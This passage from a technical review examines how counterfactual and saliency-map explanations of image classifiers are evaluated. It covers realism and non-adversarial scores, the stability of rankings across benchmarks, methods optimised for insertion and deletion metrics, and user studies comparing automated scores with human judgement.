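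Hvilshøj and colleagues recommend reporting a realism score together with one that uses other classifiers. One weakness in their evidence is that they judged by eye which counterfactuals were good and preferred their own method, which also explained a different network from the other two. Their test on FakeMNIST, an artificial dataset, provides stronger evidence. The label there depends only on a few coloured pixels in the top left corner, so a good counterfactual changes the corner and leaves the digit alone. The invertible network did this and came first on every score.

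### Sparse edits and human ratings

Boreiko and colleagues searched in pixel space, without a generative model, so that the edit would depend only on the classifier. They used an adversarially robust network for the same reason Woods and colleagues did.

The main change was to the distance measure. The L_p distance raises each pixel's change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. Under L1, changing one pixel by 1 gives a distance of 1, while changing 100 pixels by 0.1 each gives 10. A limit on L1 distance therefore favours a few extreme changes, which showed up as single pixels in unnatural colours. Under L2 both distances are 1, so L2 does not discourage faint changes all over the background. With p = 1.5 the distances are 1 and 2.2, and the edits mostly stayed on the object.

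In a user study, 18 machine-learning researchers who did not work on counterfactuals looked at edits of 94 photographs made with each distance. They could tick any number of properties for each edit.

| Property | L1 | L1.5 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 23.5% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Adds meaningful features of the target class | 37.5% | 63.1% | 64.0% |
| Subtle but understandable | 34.7% | 49.1% | 41.5% |

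L1.5 scored higher than L2 on realism and subtlety, and the two were practically equal on meaningful features. The gap in realism is less certain than its p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the test treats the ratings as independent when they came from only 18 people. On average, participants found even the L1.5 edits realistic less than 40% of the time, although one edit in the study reached 61%. The lowest-rated example was an attempt to turn a paddle into a bearskin hat, which no method could do within its budget.

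FID gave the same order for realism, but only after Boreiko and colleagues corrected for its bias toward tiny edits. They did this by also making counterfactuals from unusual photographs that do not resemble the ordinary ImageNet pictures. A tiny edit to such a photograph leaves it far from the reference set, so it gets a poor score. Averaged over ordinary and unusual photographs, FID was 14.8 for L1.5, 15.5 for L2 and 22.6 for L1.

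The most useful counterfactuals in the paper were unrealistic. When the target was "Granny Smith", a variety of apple, the edits kept adding something like text. The researchers looked through the 1,300 training photographs of that class and found watermarks on 90, 53 of them from the image library iStockphoto. They then pasted a copy of the iStockphoto watermark onto the test images. Of the pictures that an ordinary ResNet-50 labelled Granny Smith, the share that really showed one fell from 90.3% to 53.2%. A realism score would have penalised the text-like edits, although they correctly revealed a shortcut, both in the network that produced them and in others.

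### The non-adversarial rate

In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025), a second classifier checks each successful flip:

non-adversarial rate = (flips that also flip the second classifier) / (all flips).

The researchers distilled the second classifier from the first, meaning they trained it to reproduce the first network's outputs, starting from different random weights, so the two are not fully independent. If the first network recognises finches by the lichen that appears with them, a faithful counterfactual may remove the lichen and leave the bird alone. An independent network that had learned to recognise the bird would still classify the image as a finch, and the correct explanation would look adversarial. A distilled copy has the advantage that it has probably learned to use the lichen too, but it may also share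 some of the first network's weaknesses.

The paper compares SCE, the researchers' own method, with the older methods ACE, DiME and FastDiME. All four use a diffusion model. Each cell gives the flip rate followed by the non-adversarial rate, both in per cent.

| Task and network | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, ResNet-18 | 99 / 98 | 100 / 91 | 100 / 78 | 81 / 93 |
| Blond hair, ResNet-18 | 51 / 80 | 92 / 64 | 75 / 52 | 91 / 98 |
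| Smiling with a copyright tag, ResNet-18 | 34 / 56 | 89 / 12 | 58 / 15 | 94 / 100 |
| Smiling with a copyright tag, ViT-B/16 | 59 / 55 | 90 / 16 | 75 / 11 | 67 / 64 |
| Grey squares, ResNet-18 | 3 / 100 | 32 / 28 | 24 / 37 | 100 / 96 |
| Tumour tissue, ResNet-18 | 57 / 29 | 93 / 45 | 78 / 60 | 53 / 100 |

The copyright tag is a shortcut that the researchers added to photographs of smiling people. DiME flipped the ResNet-18's answer in 89% of those pictures, but only 12% of the flips carried over to the second classifier.

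The non-adversarial rate can mislead when there are few flips. ACE scored 100% on the grey squares after flipping only 3% of them. According to the paper's text, SCE has the highest non-adversarial rate on five of the six tasks, but in the published figures ACE is ahead on two. Multiplying the flip rate by the non-adversarial rate gives the share of all images with a flip that carries over. By that measure, SCE leads on five tasks but drops from second place to last on the other, smiling without a tag, with 75%.

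SCE also has an advantage in this test. It finds its edits by following the gradients of a smoothed copy distilled from the network, and the test uses another distilled copy. Edits designed around one copy may be more likely to work on the other.

### Dropping realism and closeness

In October 2026, a group with the same lead researcher stopped reporting FID, LPIPS, pixel distance and face-recognition similarity. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. First, scores such as FID apply to a set of images, while a user needs to know whether a single explanation is good. Second, an edit that spreads many small changes over the picture scores better on closeness, although a viewer learns more from one clear change.

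They kept the non-adversarial rate but no longer trust it by itself. Some adversarial patterns fool nearly every network trained on the same data, and these would pass. The measure they rely on most is Gain, which tests whether counterfactuals help to repair a network with a known shortcut. A teacher, either a person or a classifier without the shortcut, looks for counterfactuals that changed only the shortcut and adds them to the training data with their original labels. After further training,

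Gain = 100 × (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before).

The test set contains equal numbers of every combination of class and shortcut, so relying on the shortcut no longer helps. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% is a Gain of 25.

The two measures ranked SCE and the new method, DiDAE, in opposite orders on a network that classified hair colour partly by whether the person was male. SCE had a higher non-adversarial rate (96.5%, compared with 82.7%) but a lower Gain (23.4, compared with 35.5). In a random sample of its pictures, SCE often added masks and textures to the faces. These edits changed the second classifier's output too, but they showed no realistic change in hair or sex.

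This is good evidence that the non-adversarial rate can miss meaningless edits. It is weaker evidence that DiDAE is the better method, because DiDAE had used CelebA's attribute labels to learn which directions to edit in, and SCE was run only once. Gain also has problems. On the grey squares, only 8% of DiME's images had a flip that carried over, yet its Gain was 69.1, so a few useful examples may be enough to repair a simple network. The 2025 paper had reported a Gain of 9.3 for DiME on the same kind of data, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the details of the repair. Measuring Gain also requires a known shortcut, or a teacher who can recognise one.

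### How the target class changes the result

A method will look better if it is tested on easy targets, because turning a finch into a sparrow takes less editing than turning it into a fire engine. Kareem and colleagues tested five methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with every possible target class. On MNIST, a method called PIECE reached the target in 27% of its attempts, but it reached at least one target for 79% of the images. Researchers who chose a convenient target for each image could have reported 79%.

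PIECE's success rate varied widely between pairs of classes. It turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts, but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. Excluding attempts that ran out of time, the gap was still large, at 78% and 17%. The study's evidence about target classes is mostly about success rates, not the quality of the finished images.

Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) also measured quality in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*. They edited ImageNet photographs towards a closely related class, such as cheetah to leopard, and then towards ten less suitable ones, such as pizza or volcano. For ConvNeXt, the flip rate fell from 95% to 72% with the less suitable targets. The share of images that another classifier also assigned to the target fell from 40% to 15%, and LPIPS rose from 0.29 to 0.31.

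Hard targets can also distort the quality scores unnoticed, because many studies score only the images that flipped. If a method fails on every difficult pair, its score is averaged over only the easy ones.

### Ranking networks

The distance to the nearest counterfactual measures how easy a network is to fool. If a change of length 1 switches network A's output to "sparrow" and network B needs a change of length 20, A gets the better distance score, possibly because A is fragile. A shorter distance is better when comparing two methods that explain the same network, but when comparing networks, it can favour the one whose outputs depend on details that nobody can see.

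The experiment by Väth and colleagues shows this clearly because it used the same diffusion model, 300 photographs and target classes for all seven networks. The table covers six of them and uses the seventh, a UNet classifier, as the check. SimCLR is a network pre-trained without labels. The ordinary networks have noisy gradients, so in the standard set-up a robust network helps to steer the edits. The last two columns show the results without the robust network.

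| Network explained | Flip rate | UNet also answers target | LPIPS | UNet also answers target, no help | LPIPS, no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84% | 76% | 0.38 | 76% | 0.38 |
| AlexNet | 99% | 43% | 0.32 | 6% | 0.28 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 95% | 40% | 0.29 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Swin-L | 90% | 45% | 0.29 | 6% | 0.25 |
| SimCLR | 45% | 17% | 0.34 | 2% | 0.33 |
| Untrained AlexNet | 0% | 22% | 0.26 | 1% | 0.22 |

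The untrained network had the shortest distance and no flips. The robust network had the longest distance, a lower flip rate than three of the others, and a worse FID than every network except SimCLR. A ranking by closeness and realism would have put it near the bottom, even though the UNet agreed with its counterfactuals far more often than with the others'.

The untrained network is also a useful control. When the robust network helped steer the edits, 22% of the untrained network's edited images passed the UNet's check. Those changes must have come from the robust network, because the untrained network had learned nothing. A comparison that uses this help therefore partly measures the robust network. Without help, the untrained network's distance of 0.22 probably comes mostly from the diffusion model, which adds noise to every photograph and removes it again.

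Counterfactuals may describe the networks accurately even when the rate of agreement is low. Väth and colleagues take the low rate as a warning about the networks, most of which changed their answers because of features that have little to do with the class. A hospital could reasonably trust such a network less.

Using the same generator, starting images and target classes for every network removes the most obvious sources of unfairness. The generator limits which edits are possible, and an image that a network classifies with low confidence needs less change. Targets need particular care because researchers often choose the network's second most likely class, which may differ between networks. Boreiko and colleagues avoided this by using the second most likely class according to all their networks combined. The comparison should also either count every network's failures or include only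 images whose classification flipped for all of them.

The length of the edit also depends on the confidence at which the search stops. If the search in the linear example continues until the network gives "sparrow" a probability of 90%, the shortest edit has a length of 1.60. Doubling every logit cuts this length to 1.31 without changing any of the network's predicted classes. Boreiko and colleagues therefore calibrated their networks first and gave each one the same budget.

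## How stable the rankings are

An engineer who picks an attribution method from a published ranking assumes that the ranking would be similar with a different score, network or set of images. The conflicting results of COSE and IDSDS on transformers are one reason to doubt this assumption, and several research groups have tested it directly.

### Agreement from image to image

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed statistics that psychologists use to check whether a test gives consistent results. A consistent score may still measure the wrong thing, but an inconsistent one can't be a good measure of anything. They treated the images like a panel of examiners, each producing its own ranking of the attribution methods, and measured the panel's agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

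α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat rankings with an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable.

The experiment used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a small convolutional network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The four attribution methods were the plain gradient, gradient times input, DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP based on DeepLIFT) and deep Taylor decomposition, which marks only evidence in favour of the class. An edge detector served as a control. The first score was the average fall in the output as the 100 most important pixels were replaced, and the second was the same measure for the 100 least important. The third was the correlation between each pixel's value in the attribution map and the change in output when only that pixel was replaced. The table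 gives alpha for the four methods, without the edge detector.

| Score | Average colour as fill | Random colours as fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most important pixels first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least important pixels first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| One pixel at a time | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest alpha in any version of the test was 0.48, with the edge detector included. The edge detector ranked low on most images, so some of that agreement was only about its poor performance.

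Agreement may be low because one method really is better on frogs and another on trucks, in which case their ranking should change with the image. Tomsett and colleagues did find that the scores depended on the class in the picture. But even if this explains the low agreement, an average over 10,000 images is a poor guide to which map to trust for a new image.

The average rankings were not stable either. When the most important pixels were removed first, gradient times input ranked highest if they were replaced with the average colour, and DeepSHAP ranked highest if they were replaced with random colours. Removing the least important pixels first reversed the order, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition doing best and gradient times input coming last.

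The edge detector did so well because it gives low values to large areas of flat colour, and repainting parts of those areas removes little information. Gradient times input and DeepSHAP give some pixels negative values, and the test removed the most negative pixels first. On most images this did more damage than removing pixels at random, but on the 1,600 images the network classified with at most 80% confidence, it did less damage, as it should.

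The scores also disagreed about individual maps. Across images, the correlation between the one-pixel score and the score that removes the most important pixels first ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the attribution method. All these results come from one small network, and Tomsett and colleagues take them to prove only that such scores can be unreliable.

### Seventeen methods and twenty scores

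In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison, called LATEC, covering 17 attribution methods and 20 scores. Eleven of the scores measure faithfulness, six measure robustness to small changes and three measure complexity (how concise a map is). They used a ResNet-50, an EfficientNet and a transformer for each type of flat image: ImageNet, retina scans and satellite pictures. They also tested three-dimensional scans and point clouds, which brought the total to 7,560 combinations.

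Klein and colleagues tested whether the ranks each method got from different scores were closer together than random ranks would be. The test would be positive by chance about 10% of the time. On the flat images, it was positive in 44% of cases for faithfulness and 40% for robustness. With a ResNet-50, a method's faithfulness ranks had a standard deviation of about 3.4 places, compared with about 4 for a random ordering of the 14 methods that work on that network.

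Some methods' rankings were much less stable than average. Occlusion came second out of 17 on one faithfulness score and 16th on another, even after Klein and colleagues combined the results from all three datasets and networks. A method that combines attention with relevance propagation came first on three scores, including ROAD, and last on a fourth. A researcher could therefore use a standard score to recommend or dismiss either method.

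Agreement between scores can also be misleading. The three complexity scores agreed in every case, but they rated Grad-CAM and attention maps, which look tidier, as more complex than most others. Klein and colleagues suspect that the scores are flawed because they treat each pixel separately, which gives a map with a few scattered dots a better score than one with a single compact patch. Three of the robustness scores also gave nearly identical ranks because all three divide the change in the map by some other change, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent scores.

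Klein and colleagues recommend ranking the methods separately under each score, then reporting the mean, median and spread of the ranks. By that standard, Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, was the best method for faithfulness and robustness, but it was last of the 17 for complexity on flat images.

### Whether a ranking carries over

Klein and colleagues found that rankings stayed mostly the same across datasets and networks. The main exceptions were LRP and the Grad-CAM family, whose results varied with the architecture. Duan, Li and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, using a benchmark called Meta-Rank.

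Meta-Rank compares eight attribution methods on six convolutional architectures and four datasets: ImageNet and sets of satellite, food and scene images. Duan and colleagues tested only some pairings of network and dataset, and removed pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first. This gave 26 test cases, each with its own ranking of the methods. They called two rankings strongly correlated if their Spearman correlation was above 0.8.

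| What changed | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Order of removal | 0 of 9 |

Guided Backprop was among the best methods for a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet but third from last for a VGG-19 trained on dishes. The ranking hardly changed during training, however. For a ResNet-18 trained on satellite pictures, the rankings after 100 and 150 passes through the data were almost the same as after 200. A ranking therefore seems to depend on the combination of architecture and data, and a developer who trains the same network for longer probably doesn't need to repeat the comparison.

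The threshold of 0.8 is strict for eight methods. If one method drops from first place to fifth and the other seven stay in order, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (4² + 4 × 1²) / (8 × (8² − 1)) = 0.76,

which no longer counts as strong. All eight methods also work by passing a signal backwards through the network, and some are close relatives that could easily swap places. LATEC includes methods that differ far more, such as LIME, which was near the bottom on most faithfulness scores for flat images. A wide field is easier to keep in order, and this probably explains part of the disagreement between the two benchmarks.

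Duan and colleagues also tried ROAD, whose fill had made the two orders of removal agree much better in its original experiments. None of the correlations between four test cases was strong. This is weak evidence against ROAD, because they used only two pairings of network and dataset, and most comparisons changed the network and the dataset together.

Each method's score combines the 26 rankings, based on how often the method beat each of the others. Differences between these scores are log odds. Gradient times input came first with 2.32 and Integrated Gradients second with 2.07. With a gap of 0.25, the winner is expected to beat the runner-up in about 56% of test cases, so the top two are nearly tied. Deconvolution's last place, with a score of −3.97, is much more certain.

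### Adding maps that should lose

Researchers can also check a score by adding a dummy map, one that contains no information about the network, and seeing whether it ranks last. Tomsett and colleagues' edge detector was such a dummy, and one of their scores ranked it near the top. In *M4*, Li, Du and colleagues added random maps to a comparison on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. These are some of their results for a ResNet-50, where higher is better except for infidelity.

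| Map | Most important first | Gap between the two orders | Infidelity | Finding painted patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.008 | 3.015 | 0.078 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 2.323 | 0.998 |

Grad-CAM's 0.628 is barely better than the random map's score in the top row, which also looks respectable because removing enough pixels in any order ruins the prediction. The choice of fill can have the same effect. On the breast MRI scans, black patches made a random map look as good as real ones. The second score subtracts the result for one order of removal from the result for the other. A random map scores almost zero on this measure because it does equally well in both orders, and Grad-CAM moves from last of the three real methods to first. The painted patches in the last column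 distinguish the dummy from the real methods, but the test is too easy to distinguish the real methods from one another.

M4 also includes a consensus score, which compares one network's map with the average of the maps for nine networks. Li and colleagues don't report this score for the random map. An edge detector produces the same map for every network, so each map would match the average exactly and get a perfect score.

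Across all combinations of network and attribution method, the strongest positive correlation between any two scores was 0.58, for the consensus score and the gap between the two orders. The first score in the table and the gap had a correlation of only 0.29, even though the gap is partly calculated from that score. Because these figures mix different networks, some of the agreement and disagreement may come from the networks' confidence and not from the maps.

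### Methods built to win

A developer can also design an attribution method to score well on the test. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) do this openly in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, arguing that if the areas under the insertion and deletion curves measure faithfulness, a method should optimise those areas directly.

Their method, Ra-NEM, attaches a second network to the classifier and trains it to draw maps while the classifier stays fixed. The area under the insertion curve is the average probability over every possible number of restored pixels:

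area = (1/d) × Σ p(k), for k from 1 to d,

where d is the number of pixels and p(k) is the probability of the original class with only the top k pixels visible. Calculating every term would take far too long, so at each training step the software picks a few values of k at random, hides everything below the top k and runs the classifier. It then adjusts the second network to raise the probability. Ranking pixels normally gives no usable gradient, because a tiny change in the map either leaves the order alone or swaps two pixels abruptly. Møller and colleagues therefore use a gradual cut-off to compute the gradient, and add random noise to the ranking so that training tries different orders.

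Ra-NEM was tested on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, using the insertion area minus the deletion area as the score. It averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients, and took 0.004 seconds per map, against 12.8 for RISE. Although Ra-NEM was trained for this score, it came first on only three of the networks. On VGG16 it came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE.

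Ra-NEM kept its lead on a ConvNeXt network when the fill changed:

| Method | Zero | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.466 | 0.429 | 0.261 |
| RISE | 0.267 | 0.266 | 0.198 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.191 | 0.138 | 0.160 |

But Møller and colleagues used these same three fills in training, so the table doesn't show how well Ra-NEM would do with a new one. With blur, its lead over RISE fell from about 0.2 to 0.06.

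Ra-NEM also did well on other measures, though none of them is a strong independent test. On ResNet-50, blanking its top-ranked 17% of the picture changed the prediction, compared with 24% for RISE, but this measure is nearly the same as the deletion test. Its maps changed least under small noise, but a map that never changed would score best on that test. Its maps also changed when Møller and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights. The second network works from the classifier's internal features, so this would happen even if it had simply learned to use those features to outline objects. The result is therefore not evidence that Ra-NEM had learned more than that, although Møller and colleagues treat it as such.

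*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on this question. Its method, AHA, also trains a second network to optimise the two areas. The paper compares AHA with MDA, an older method that searches for the best order of patches separately for each photograph, and with TIS, which removes sets of patches from a transformer's input and records the effect. TIS is not tuned to the areas. The table shows results for a ViT-B/16, with higher scores being better. The first two rows give the insertion area minus the deletion area, and the last gives the gap between the two orders of removal.

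| Test | TIS | MDA | AHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDA's own protocol, 5,000 photographs | 0.565 | 0.624 | 0.716 |
| Three fills averaged, 50,000 photographs | 0.496 | 0.456 | 0.473 |
| ROAD, the same 5,000 photographs | 0.543 | 0.498 | 0.555 |

Both tuned methods beat TIS under MDA's protocol, which uses black for deletion, blur for insertion, and photographs that the network classifies with high confidence. With three fills and the full set of photographs, TIS moved from last to first. AHA regained the lead, with 0.527, after three extra rounds of optimisation on each photograph. Under ROAD, MDA again fell behind TIS, and AHA's lead shrank to 0.012. The second row changes both the fills and the photographs, so we can't tell from it which mattered more, but the third row uses the same photographs as the first. Most of the tuned methods' advantage on those photographs therefore came from the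 way the test removed pixels.

Schinagl and colleagues also trained a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with a small white circle in every photograph of sunglasses. An AHA network trained for the original classifier missed the circle at first and marked it only after several rounds of optimisation against the altered classifier. They present this as a strength of the extra rounds. It also means that anyone who updates a classifier but keeps the old explainer may get maps of the features the previous version used.

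### Fifteen methods and simple controls

A new method may also win a comparison for a reason other than the one its developers give. Several recent versions of Integrated Gradients replace the black baseline and the straight path with a curved path from a generative model. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) tested whether the generative model is responsible for the improvement. They used nine scores to compare 15 attribution methods on ImageNet, pet breeds and flowers, with a ResNet-50 and a transformer. Five scores measure faithfulness, three measure whether the map falls on the object, and one measures whether the map changes when the user asks about a different class.

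They changed one ingredient at a time. First they kept the generated baseline and straightened the path. With a diffusion model, the straight path did significantly better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in three. With a second type of generative model, it did better in ten and worse in 13. Then they gave each photograph a baseline generated for another photograph, which helped more often than it hurt. Finally they dropped the generative model and used random noise as the baseline. These are the averages for four versions:

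| Version of Integrated Gradients | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Better of the two generative versions | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| One random baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| Average over 16 random baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 |

Kavak and Wachinger's own method, which averages over 16 random baselines, came first on seven of the nine scores and second on the other two. Every faithfulness test replaced pixels with the average colour of the training images, which may put the black baseline at a disadvantage. A map with a black baseline gives no credit to black pixels, but replacing them with mid-grey changes the picture and may change the output. Still, the result fits with other comparisons. Expected Gradients, which also averages over baselines, did best in LATEC, and a random baseline gave Integrated Gradients the best result of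 any general-purpose method under IDSDS.

The nine scores were also useful because a comparison based only on whether maps fell on the object would have recommended Guided Backprop. On ResNet-50, the brightest pixel in its map fell on the object in 84% of images, a higher rate than for most of the other methods. But the map was almost identical when Kavak and Wachinger asked for a random other class, with a similarity of 0.98, and its values had practically no correlation with changes in the output.

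### What a ranking has to report

Every ranking should include a random map, scored on the same images with the same fill, so that readers can see how much of a method's score any map would get. An edge detector is a stricter control, because its output can look like a real explanation.

The comparison also needs several kinds of perturbation, including both orders of removal and at least one fill that no competing method used in training. If the ranking changes with the fill, separate results are more informative than an average, which would have hidden MDA's fall from second place to last.

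Average scores need a measure of spread across images. Suppose method A beats method B by an average of 0.02 over 10,000 images, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 across images. The standard error is 0.2/100, or 0.002, so the lead is ten standard errors and almost certainly not due to chance. But if the differences follow a bell curve, A gives the better-scoring map on only 54% of images. Møller and colleagues report that all their differences were highly significant, but a doctor looking at one scan would learn more from the percentage of images on which each method won.

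Readers need to know how well the rankings agree across images, networks, datasets and scores. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among many rankings, and Spearman's correlation measures it between two. Either figure should come with the number of methods, since moving one method four places lowers Spearman's correlation from 1 to 0.76 among eight methods but only to 0.98 among 17. Scores that are close variants of each other should count as one.

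## How automated scores compare with human judgement

A saliency map can score well on every automated test and still be no use to the doctor who reads it. Researchers have therefore compared automated scores with people's opinions of explanations and with how well people perform tasks using them. Agreement is usually weak, but how much this matters depends on what the researchers asked people to do.

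### Preference, prediction and decisions

Some studies ask people to choose the explanation they prefer, or to rate explanations for qualities such as clarity and trustworthiness. Others test whether people who have seen explanations can predict the network's answers to new images. Still others measure whether explanations help people make better decisions, such as whether to accept a network's diagnosis.

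These measures can disagree, as the network that recognises finches by their lichen shows. Suppose a tester has ten new photographs each of finches on lichen, finches on telephone wires, sparrows on lichen and sparrows on wires. The network answers "finch" for the 20 pictures with lichen and "sparrow" for the other 20, so it classifies half of the 40 correctly.

Most people would probably prefer a map that traces the beak to one that marks the branch, even though the branch map could help them predict the network's answer correctly for all 40 photographs. Anyone who believed the beak map would expect the network to recognise finches wherever they appear, and would be right for only 20.

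Viewers' decisions to accept or reject an answer are harder to interpret. A viewer who knows birds can tell which answers are right without any map. A viewer who doesn't might accept every answer after seeing the beak map and reject every answer after seeing the branch map, and would be right 20 times out of 40 with either map.

Of the human measures, how well people predict the network's output is the most likely to track faithfulness, because predicting the output requires information about what the network uses. The two are still only loosely related, since a map shows where the network found its evidence and the viewer must work out what that evidence was. People's preferences among maps mostly reflect how plausible the maps look. The decisions people make with the help of a map also depend on what they already know and how often the network is right.

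In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, excluding any that measured only opinions. Of the 47 studies that included a condition without maps, 55% found a benefit, 30% found harm and 70% found no effect. The figures exceed 100% in total because a study could report several outcomes. Benefits were more common when the task was about the network, especially when people had to detect a bias in it. When people had to classify the images themselves, Müller found no convincing evidence that maps helped. However, maps used as feedback during training did help people learn to distinguish similar categories.

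Fourteen of the 68 studies also compared people's performance with automated scores. Müller concludes that the two typically diverge, whether the scores measure fidelity to the network or overlap with regions that people select. One reason may be that the quality of the map often made little difference to performance, so measuring it would not help predict how well people did. In one study, for example, people estimated age from faces equally well with normal and distorted maps.

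### Accepting or rejecting an answer

The most detailed comparison for decisions about images is *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021). Participants saw a photograph along with the answer and confidence of a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet, and decided whether the answer was right. In the main study, 161 non-experts saw ImageNet photographs and another 159 saw photographs from Stanford Dogs, a 120-breed subset of ImageNet.

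Each participant had the same type of help throughout. Some saw only the confidence, and others also saw one of the following:

- a Grad-CAM map
- an extremal perturbation map, which marks the small set of pixels that best preserves the network's score for the class
- a salient-object map, in which a separate network marks the most noticeable object without any information about the ResNet-34
- the three training images of the predicted class that the ResNet-34 represents most similarly to the photograph

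For each dataset, the researchers used 150 photographs that the network classified correctly, 150 that it misclassified and 150 that they had altered to fool it. Each participant answered 30 test questions, mixed with 10 easy ones to check their attention. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. The last two columns leave out the altered photographs.

| Help in addition to confidence | ImageNet | Dogs | Dogs, network right | Dogs, network wrong |
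|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 | 75.1 | 41.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 | 77.9 | 39.5 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 | 79.0 | 32.5 |
| Salient object | 72.1 | 61.7 | 71.2 | 46.2 |
| Three similar images | 76.1 | 57.2 | 79.6 | 33.0 |

The network was wrong about two thirds of these pictures, far more than in ordinary use. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated the results for a normal mix of unaltered photographs. On ImageNet, a simple rule that accepts the network's answer whenever its confidence is above a threshold was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8%, and the best result with a map was 88.8%. On dogs, the simple rule reached 81.1%. People shown only the confidence or any type of map did worse, and only those shown similar images did better, at 82.9%.

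Most of the explanations made people more likely to accept the network's answers about dogs. People accepted 73% of the answers when they saw extremal perturbation maps, compared with 67% when they saw only the network's confidence. This helped when the network was right but hurt when it was wrong.

The salient-object map is the most useful control because it contains no information about how the ResNet-34 reached its answer. On ImageNet, people who used it did about as well as those who used Grad-CAM or extremal perturbation maps, with no statistically significant difference. On dog images, they did significantly better than those who used extremal perturbation maps. Since a map unrelated to the model's reasoning helped people at least as much as these explanations did, the task can't measure how faithful an explanation is to the model.

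Nguyen and colleagues then compared people's accuracy with three automated scores, using the 150 correctly classified photographs from each dataset. The scores were the pointing game, the localisation test and the amount of overlap that test is based on. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.21, 0.15 and 0.22. For Grad-CAM on dogs and extremal perturbation on both datasets, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

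These low correlations are weaker evidence against automated scoring than they seem. All three scores measure whether a map marks the object, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. None of them involves a perturbation, so the study doesn't show how deletion, ROAD or IDSDS would have compared with human judgement. The network was also right about every photograph in this part of the study, so the correct decision was always to accept its answer. People's accuracy on those photographs therefore measures how well a map persuades them, which a misleading map could also do.

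The human results were also noisy, because only about two people saw each picture with each type of help. With Grad-CAM, people were right about 89% of the correctly classified ImageNet photographs. Suppose the true chance of a right answer varied between photographs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance of the true chance would be 0.010, and asking only two people would add about 0.044. Even a score that matched the true chance exactly would then have a correlation of only

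√(0.010 / (0.010 + 0.044)) = 0.43

with the measured accuracy. In that case, the observed 0.22 would be about half the highest possible value. Nobody knows the real spread, so the ceiling could be higher or lower.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 researchers in machine learning and computer vision. Five saw Grad-CAM maps and averaged 68.0%, while six saw images similar to the input and averaged 76.7%. The groups are too small for a firm conclusion, but familiarity with attribution methods did not obviously make the maps more useful.

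### Predicting the network's answers

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) ran an online study to test whether maps from layer-wise relevance propagation help people predict an image classifier's output. The maps helped participants notice some of the features the network responded to, but gave them very limited help in predicting its output for new images.

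The maps may not have been good enough. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) examined this possibility, also using images, in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*. They tested maps from SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, along with an oracle map, an artificial explanation designed to be easy to understand and to point strongly to the right answer. No map, not even the oracle, significantly improved people's ability to choose between networks or to predict how a network would respond to a changed image, though the maps did help people describe the networks more accurately. The nonsignificant results don't rule out a small benefit, but the oracle's failure suggests that a better attribution method would not have been enough.

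Müller summarises three 2022 experiments by Colin and colleagues that had more encouraging results. In each, participants had to predict the network's answer, but the task was difficult for a different reason. Maps helped when the network relied on a bias and when it told two similar kinds of leaf apart, but not when it often confused two similar species of fox. Müller suggests that the maps looked almost the same whether the network was right or wrong about the fox, so people could learn nothing from them.

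Colin and colleagues also included a control much like the salient-object map, calculated from the image without using the network. People who saw it predicted the network's answers less well than people who saw no map, while real maps improved predictions. The prediction task could therefore distinguish maps that contained information about the network from maps that only looked sensible, which the accept-or-reject task could not. This is good evidence that prediction is the best human check on faithfulness. But Müller lists this work among the studies in which automated fidelity scores diverged from people's performance, so the scores did not identify the most helpful maps even on a suitable task.

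Researchers can also ask people directly what the network used. In an experiment from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), the paper that introduced TCAV, 50 people looked at photographs and saliency maps and judged which of two concepts mattered more to the network. According to Müller, the concepts were the content of the image and a caption. The participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

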